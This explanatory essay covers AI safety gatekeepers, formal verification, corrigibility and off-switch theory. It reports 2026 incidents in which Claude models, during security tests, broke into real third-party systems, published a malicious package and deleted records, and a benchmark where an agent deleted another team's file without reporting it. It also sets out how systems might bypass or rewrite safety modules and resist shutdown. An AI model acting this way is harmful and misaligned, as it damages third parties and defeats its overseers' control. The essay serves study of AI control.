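Like a shield, the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modeling the world an AI acts in may be easier than explaining the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They accept that only experience will show where this is true.

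### One change to a power grid

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls the working version of this design a gatekeeper. Some AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, and others would search for proofs. Further training would turn a powerful model into a network whose behaviour is easier to verify. One suggested use was balancing electricity supply and demand, which cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3 according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

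A small example with invented numbers shows what such a proof would contain. A town gets its electricity from two transmission lines, a wind farm and a gas plant. Each line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The plant is producing 60 MW, and an AI controller proposes switching it off for the next hour to save fuel. The world model has one equation and two limits:

load on the lines = demand − wind − plant

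demand ≤ 130 MW, wind ≥ 20 MW

The specification requires each line to be able to carry the whole load if the other fails. With the plant off, the load could reach 130 − 20 − 0 = 110 MW, so no proof exists and the gatekeeper rejects the change. The controller then proposes running the plant at 20 MW. The load can now be at most 130 − 20 − 20 = 90 MW, so the gatekeeper allows the change.

That last sum is the proof certificate. It covers every combination of demand and wind within the limits, including those that have never occurred, and nobody needs to know why the controller chose 20 MW. A real grid has far more lines and more difficult physics, so finding a proof would be much harder, but checking one would still be comparatively easy. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

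The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the proof doesn't establish. Demand has to stay below 130 MW, and the wind farm has to supply at least 20 MW. The surviving line must be able to carry 100 MW on a hot afternoon, and the plant must obey the command. As with a shield, the specification must cover every danger that matters, and the controller must be unable to bypass the gatekeeper. People therefore have to audit the model and the specification.

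The limit on demand also accounts for the town's residents, whose individual behaviour nobody can predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model should allow a set of possible human behaviours and the verifier should check all of them. A wider set is safer but more restrictive. For example, if demand might reach 150 MW, the plant would have to keep producing at least 30 MW.

The model may still be wrong. If the probability of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a system that is provably safe according to the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least:

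(1 − ε)^n

Small chances of error add up here, as they do for a shield that limits the risk of each step. If the grid's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would require a model that was wrong in about one hour per century. The grid would probably do better than this, because an error in the model doesn't always overload a line, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. ε is also an estimate that somebody has to support with data.

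Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare the world with the model while the system runs. If demand passed 130 MW, the monitor would hand control to a simple backup system, which might restart the plant at full power. The system needs a backup because switching off the AI may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. They also suggest short-term approvals that expire unless the verifier renews them, since it is easier to prove something about the next hour than about the next year.

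### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA committed £59 million over four years to find out whether gatekeepers could work. Dalrymple's 2024 plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI that people could verify, and applications. He wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The larger aim was to persuade the main developers and governments that they could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He estimated that they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

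In November 2025 the agency dropped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explains why in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. His new candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

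ARIA later also cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency explains that it had hoped to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. In making that plan, ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it concluded that events had disproved this. A gatekeeper on the town's grid would constrain the controller behind it but wouldn't stop somebody else's AI from attacking the grid over the internet.

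Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The programme would make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives another reason for the change, which is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools, and it is now spending £22 million on eight security projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

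ARIA has set aside the larger physical demonstrations that would have tested gatekeepers, and the programme ends in 2027. Most of the programme's effort now goes into proving things about software, where AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce. But ARIA doesn't say that gatekeepers failed, and Ammann still lists energy and transport among later uses.

### How cheap proof has become

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification on every input, rather than testing it on some. The classic example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.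 But *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model's mistakes do little harm when it writes proofs. If the model writes an invalid proof, a small proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. An opaque and unreliable network can therefore write the proofs without anyone having to trust it.

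In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned these existing tests into statements about all inputs and then proved them. It also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

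The guarantee is exact and fairly narrow. It covers 239 entry points, the places where the test programs feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program will exit normally for any input below 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

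The proofs don't cover larger inputs or functions that the test programs never call. They also don't generally show that a library's answers are right. A sorting function could return a list in the wrong order without crashing. Similarly, even if somebody proved that the airline's gate would never crash on a strange booking record, the gate might still let an agent cancel a trip that had already been flown.

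Ruling that out requires a proof that the gate follows its policy, like the one for LeanGuard. Claude did produce a proof of this stronger kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, complies with the published standard. The seL4 proof was also of the stronger kind, so comparing its 20 person-years directly with the work on the 123 libraries would be misleading, but the effort required has still fallen enormously.

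Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Using RISC-V limits the proofs' immediate use, because most servers and desktop computers have x86 chips, which are harder to model. That gap is already closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire run of an x86 Linux program.

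When proofs are this easy to produce, people have more reason to worry about what each one proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked an AI model to formalise a toolkit for building agents and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but say it doesn't show that the code is correct, because a proof is only as good as its specification and its formal model. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying this, but Ammann agrees. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

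### What the Mars lander's proof left out

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the lander malfunction. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that they proved nothing about the landing. A faulty transistor could have stopped the computer, and the proof didn't cover the Martian atmosphere. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

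Dickson thinks that guaranteed safe AI has a worse version of the same problem, because the threats that worry people most involve human bodies and minds. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order can't produce anything harmful would require predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do inside a person over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

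Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the DNA proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was much more modest. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which doesn't require simulating bodies. The machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never makes a sequence on the list. But in the same paper, they also propose an AI that verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, using a model of how molecules cause disease. Dickson's objection is strong against this second proposal but has little force against the first. The first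 offers less protection, though, because a newly designed virus wouldn't be on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection that the world is too complex to model, and they have several answers. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is right in principle, but for the DNA machine the resulting guarantee might be too weak to be useful.

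They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose the most predictable one, whereas a gatekeeper has to be right about every action it admits. The gatekeeper can block whatever it can't model, but the general AI behind it would then lose much of its usefulness. The gatekeeper's model also has to be readable by the people who audit it, while an attacker's knowledge can remain in its weights in a form people can't read.

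Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs into a world model at least lets regulators and the public see and challenge them. This is a real advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down, but it doesn't make the assumptions true, and Dickson objects mainly to the word "guarantee".

AI may help with the modelling too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, criticise proposed specifications, and find cases where two specifications disagree. Dickson expected AI to be useful for proofs but doubted that it would transform modelling before superintelligence arrived. The results of October 2026 support the first prediction but leave the second open, because a processor comes with a precise description, unlike a human body.

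Dickson also asks how the buyer of a provably safe machine could know that the proof describes the machine they received, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. This is easier to check for software, because a user can compare a program with the verified copy bit by bit. For hardware, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Somebody using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect either. Ammann lists matching proofs to systems among the programme's unsolved problems.

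### Programs and their effects

These disagreements stem from the difference between a program's behavior and its effects on the world. A processor's designers define exactly what each instruction does, so a proof can cover a program's behavior on every possible input. The proven result can still fail if the chip departs from its definition, but manufacturers work hard to prevent that. No such definition exists for how a town uses electricity or how a reader responds to advice. People have to infer these things from observation, and any mistakes they make carry over into the proof.

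Suppose an AI runs the town's grid and also writes to its residents. This table lists properties its owners might want to prove, from easiest to hardest.

| Property | What a proof has to model |
|---|---|
| The software never crashes | The code and the processor |
| It never writes to an address outside an approved list | The same, plus the list |
| No transmission line overloads | The same kinds of thing, plus equipment, weather and demand |
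| Nobody comes to harm by following its advice | The residents, their circumstances and what they do next |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the last row is difficult. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One alternative is to require that the AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs, which existing explanation tools don't provide.

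Another option is to specify something measurable that usually goes with harm, such as complaints. A capable system might then lower the measure without reducing the harm, for instance by making it difficult to complain. The specification could instead use a neural network to recognise harm and apply exact logic to the network's outputs. As with any concept extractor, the proof would then hold for whatever the network had learned to classify as harmful.

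Sometimes it helps to specify what the whole system must do instead of what each part must do. Nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision and require a car to avoid one. To prove that the car will meet this requirement, they still need an assumption about how often its vision fails.

Replacing a property from the bottom of the table with one from the top is often more practical, as when guardrails cap an agent's daily payments. This works only if a simple limit keeps the harm small, and there may be no such limit for much of what a general AI does, particularly what it writes. For example, the AI that runs the town's grid could send residents letters that no proof covers, even if every change it makes to the power lines has one.

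## Why might a capable system get round a module or rewrite it?

The AI that runs the grid could send a harmful letter without trying to evade anything, because nobody wrote a check for letters. A system that searches for the best way to reach a goal is a greater worry, because it will tend to take unchecked actions more often than chance would suggest, even if avoiding the module isn't one of its goals.

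### The next-best plan

Suppose the airline scores its agent on customer satisfaction, and the agent compares three ways of handling Wednesday's customer. The scores are invented.

| Plan | Score | Does the gate block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the flown trip and refund it | 100 | Yes |
| Send a travel certificate for the same amount | 98 | No |
| Hand the customer to a human, as the policy intends | 60 | No |

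The airline installs the gate hoping to get the third plan. But the agent picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, so it sends the certificate, which scores almost as well as the refund because it does almost the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, is named after this pattern. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the banned plan.

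In Arbital's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. Once it is capable enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to new drugs that aren't on any list, then to paying people to hand out the heroin, and the programmers widen the penalty each time. Eventually it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the penalty appears to work until the AI can think of something else that it doesn't cover.

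A more capable system can think of more plans, so it is more likely to find one that a safety rule doesn't cover. Suppose a rule has a 95% chance of covering any given variant of a forbidden plan, independently of the others. An agent that can think of 10 variants has a 40% chance of finding at least one that the rule missed (1 − 0.95^10). With 100 variants, the chance is over 99%.

Some tasks are simple enough to avoid the problem. In tic-tac-toe, someone who bans the centre square can check all the other squares and confirm that none does the same job. Chess has too many positions to check this way, but its programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the goal. An airline can't list every possible action or define good service exactly.

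Arbital therefore recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. If handing the customer over were the only action on the list, the agent would do that. LeanGuard works this way, and as a result it blocked a lot of legitimate work in tests. An agent can also use a permitted action for an unintended purpose, such as putting a false figure in a reply it is allowed to send.

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this but thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI to maximise a goal and then patch out the bad solutions, because the approach looks doomed from the start. Today's language models are not simple maximisers either, but an agent that developers train on customer satisfaction and then restrict with a gate comes fairly close to the design he thought unlikely.

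### Which assumption each route breaks

A search can find gaps other than actions that no rule names. Each of the five assumptions behind a module's guarantee corresponds to a general way to get round the module.

| Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | A harmful action that breaks no rule, such as sending the certificate |
| The model of the world is adequate | An effect that the model leaves out |
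| The observations are true | Influence over the records or sensors that the module reads |
| The module checks every relevant action | A tool or a person outside the module's reach |
| The module stays intact | The power to change it, or to persuade someone who can |

A system can take the first two routes without knowing that the module exists. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program had no concept of a radio or of cheating, and kept this design because it scored well.

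To use the other three routes, the system must influence the module's inputs, an unguarded channel or the module itself. Builders can try to prevent this, but isolating the module doesn't correct a faulty specification.

### Why a system might keep its goals but remove its rules

The most drastic route is to rewrite the module, and the standard argument for why a system might do this starts from its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, including protecting their goals from change, unless something explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his lecture on the paper, he gives the example of an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them. Its future self would then work against what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Similarly,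 a chess robot has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't play chess while it is off.

Omohundro also considered barriers. Builders might keep a system away from its own code, or give it an aversion to changing itself. If a change would serve the system's goals, he argued, a powerful system would treat either measure as a problem to solve. (He allowed a few exceptions to goal protection. In a conflict, for instance, a system might adopt a costly desire for revenge because rivals who knew about it would be less likely to attack.)

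By this argument, a system could have a reason either to protect a safety module or to get round it, depending on its goals. If obeying the cancellation rule is one of the airline agent's goals, the agent has a reason to protect the rule. If its only goal is to satisfy customers, the rule is another obstacle to that goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. All three can make any change to themselves at any time, but they judge changes differently:

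- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal, but predicts its later actions as if the change would not affect them.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how the change would affect its later actions.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. The agent adds up its marks over time:

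value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the marks at each step, from 0 to 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later marks count for less. If γ is 0.9, getting full marks at every step forever gives a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose an agent that keeps trying to win averages 0.5 per step, for a total of 5, and one that has stopped trying averages 0.1, for a total of 1.

| Agent | Value it expects if it changes its goal | Value it expects if it doesn't | Result |
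|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May change it by accident |
| Realistic | 1 | 5 | Keeps its goal |

A system can therefore have unlimited power to rewrite itself and no reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally for its goal, any changes it makes to itself will leave it acting optimally. But if its designers got the goal wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that would change what the agent observes without changing its goal.

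The proof does not protect a safety module either, because it applies to an agent that starts out acting optimally for its goal. A rule that keeps the agent from a higher-scoring plan makes its behaviour less than optimal, so removing the rule would be an improvement as judged by the agent's own goal.

### Are rules easier to edit than weights?

If a system could edit both its weights and the rules of a symbolic component, the rules would be easier to change. Removing the test for departed segments from the airline's gate means changing one line, and anyone who can read the line knows what the change will do. A network that had learned the same policy would store it in an unknown set of weights. Even researchers struggle to edit networks precisely, as Basu and colleagues found when they tried to correct a model's missed hazards.

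Omohundro argues that a capable system would be very careful about changing itself, because a mistake could permanently alter its goals. If he is right, the difference between opaque weights and a separate file of rules matters more. A system editing its own opaque weights would be likely to make such a mistake, but it could delete a rule from a separate file and leave its goals exactly as they were.

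On the other hand, readable rules make tampering easier to detect and repair, because an inspector can see which line has changed and restore it. A hash can reveal a change to any file, but if the file contains weights, the inspector learns only that something is different. If the model is still learning, its weights change all the time, so a changed hash may not indicate tampering.

Whether the agent can write to the file therefore matters more than whether people can read it. Builders can keep the gate on a separate computer and give the agent no means of changing it. The agent may still be able to read the rules, which would help it find gaps in them.

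Locking the rules in a neurosymbolic predictor is not enough if the concept extractor keeps learning. The meaning of "segment flown" can then drift, as in a reasoning shortcut, and the unchanged rule may permit cancellations it used to block.

### When a system has reason to keep its off switch

Locks would matter less if the system had a reason to leave the module alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*, which models a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

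Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.8, and −20 otherwise:

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switching itself off = 0

waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the person knows whether the action would be good and stops the robot only if it would be bad. The switch lets the robot benefit from information it lacks, so disabling the switch would lower its score by 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, the robot always has some reason to wait.

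Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting becomes:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is less than 4 if the person is wrong more than a third of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, it takes fewer human errors to make waiting the worse choice.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
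|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, but they conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is not fully rational, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Sometimes the robot is right to ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

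Builders can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The game also assumes that waiting has no drawbacks and that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source of this information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

A safety module can take the person's place in the game, but only if its refusals carry information. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. A crude module can make waiting worse than acting at once. One of the judges that Ray tested missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With those error rates, waiting in the example above is worth 0.8 × 0.22 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.01 × (−20), or about 1.7, compared with 4 for acting at once. Even a robot that was trying to help would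 have a reason to bypass that judge.

### Why it is hard to build a system that accepts correction

The robot in the game has the right goal and a sound way of learning what the person wants. Soares and colleagues point out that builders may get the method of learning wrong. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and plan to object if it behaves alarmingly. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would look for evidence. But it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

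Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. Even a shutdown button is hard to design. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, but should not prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise work normally.

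One approach is to reward the AI for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the AI has a reason to prevent the press. If it is too large, the AI has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by behaving badly. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a payment f that makes the two outcomes equally valuable:

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

U_N is the score for normal work, U_S is the score for shutting down, and E means the expected value. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the AI receives an extra 7 when someone presses the button, so it has no reason to try to prevent or cause the press.

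But the AI also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and software that ignores the button is slightly cheaper to write. The cheaper software raises the value of normal work to 10.1 and lowers the value of shutting down to −50, because the machines would keep running. The compensation for shutting down rises to 60.1, so the AI expects 10.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it writes the cheaper software.

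The AI can also raise its score by linking the button to bad outcomes. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5. If it arranges for tails to trigger the button, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score for normal work rises to 10. The compensation for a button press then gives it 10 points for tails as well.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. They argue that this would avoid some of the dangerous side effects of other goals and create trip wires for dangerous capabilities. The obvious risk is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but they believe their proposal can overcome this risk.

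Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) gives an AI five objectives: waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating the safety objectives. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the best policy is always to wait, even if the person's judgment is poor. The first objective rewards waiting directly, which makes this result less surprising.

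Nayebi also has a proof for many steps that covers any systems the AI builds, but it applies only to extremely short-sighted agents, which value a reward at the next step less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. Nayebi does not present the design as a ready solution for current language models, and developers would still have to train a network to have the five objectives.

Soares and colleagues doubt that restraints are a good substitute for the right motives. They argue that if a toaster burns the bread, engineers should correct the design instead of adding a cooling part to counteract the heat. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. This is a good reason to work on motives but not to leave out the gate, because engineers can check a gate today and can't yet confirm a large network's goals.

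### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, go further and argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could determine whether running any given program would harm people.
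2. Take any program T and write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T stops.
4. By Turing's proof, nothing can reveal this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, explains that the proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not verifying a particular one. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The proof therefore shows much less than IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* suggests. That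 article, from the institute of one of the researchers, presents the result as showing that people could not control a superintelligent AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs are predictable. To apply their result to superintelligence, they assume that such a system must be able to run any program. CSER replies that builders could design a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

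The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control must stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A real gate can refuse all doubtful cases. The airline's gate checks a flight record rather than predicting what the agent will do, so it works equally well if the agent can run any program, as long as the agent has no other way into the booking system.

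The result matters more for agents that write and run their own code, because no gate can determine what every such program will eventually do. Engineers can still check whether a program does anything forbidden in its first minute on a given input by running it in isolation for a minute. In work on corrigibility, Nayebi similarly proves that no program can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, but that an efficient check is possible for a limited number of steps. CSER adds that even a program that is predictable in principle may be too complex to predict in practice, which is probably the more serious obstacle with large neural networks.

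### Motive and access

To defeat a module deliberately, a system needs a reason, an available route and the ability to find that route. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe can rewrite itself in any way, but has no reason to make itself worse at its goal. A chess program might win more games if it could move its pawns backwards, but it has no route, because a correct rules program will reject the move no matter how well the chess program plays.

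A capable system might bypass or rewrite a module simply because the module blocks an ordinary task. The system doesn't have to be hostile or want freedom. It often has a way around the module because its work requires the same access. A coding agent, for example, would be of little use if it couldn't change files or run programs.

Engineers can check an agent's access more easily than its motives. They can list the accounts with permission to change the gate and make sure the agent's is not among them. But somebody has to be able to correct the gate when its rule is wrong, and a system that could persuade that person to change it would not need its own access.

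## What have current models done when rules or limits stood in their way?

In 2026 several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. Their task pushed them towards other people's computers, and the internet connection gave them a way to get there. Anthropic assessed four such incidents that September.

### Four break-ins during security tests

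All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find text hidden on a target machine. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with its released models, as is standard in such tests.

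| Model | What it did | How it viewed its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, then used a login leaked by one of the 15 machines that installed it to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Believed it was on a copy of the internet, then realised it wasn't and stopped |
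| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted records at a company that had a similar name to its fictional target | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

None of these models defeated a working safety module, because no module was checking their actions. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but it wasn't. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A firewall that allows connections only to a short list of machines is about as simple as a symbolic check can be, and it would have applied regardless of what the models believed about their surroundings.

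Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the models had behaved badly, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

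Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions similar behaviour in a separate test, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. The model, again running without its safeguards against hacking, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### "It's only a simulation"

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had trusted those statements too much.

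The main evidence came from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of tool output from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such a sign in only about 1% of its actions.

Researchers then reran the model from a point just before it committed to uploading the package, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs with or without these signs. If the belief in a simulation had been the whole cause, weakening it should have made the model more cautious, so the model's written explanation did poorly on the usual test for faithfulness. The belief did have some influence, because when researchers added a line stating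 outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Reminders of the rules wore off quickly. In another set of reruns, a message told Mythos 5 to deal only with the machines named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the message came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it worked for three turns in between. A gate doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same test to every action.

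Anthropic also tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One that read the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The judge from Claude Code, which doesn't see an agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. The classifiers that ship with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three.

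In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know how they would behave on real systems.

### Cheating on ordinary work

Hacking exercises are an unusual setting because the model's task is to attack something. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and averages the share of runs with cheating in each scenario.

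*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of behaviour that counted as cheating: tampering with whatever scored the work, reaching the goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

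| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
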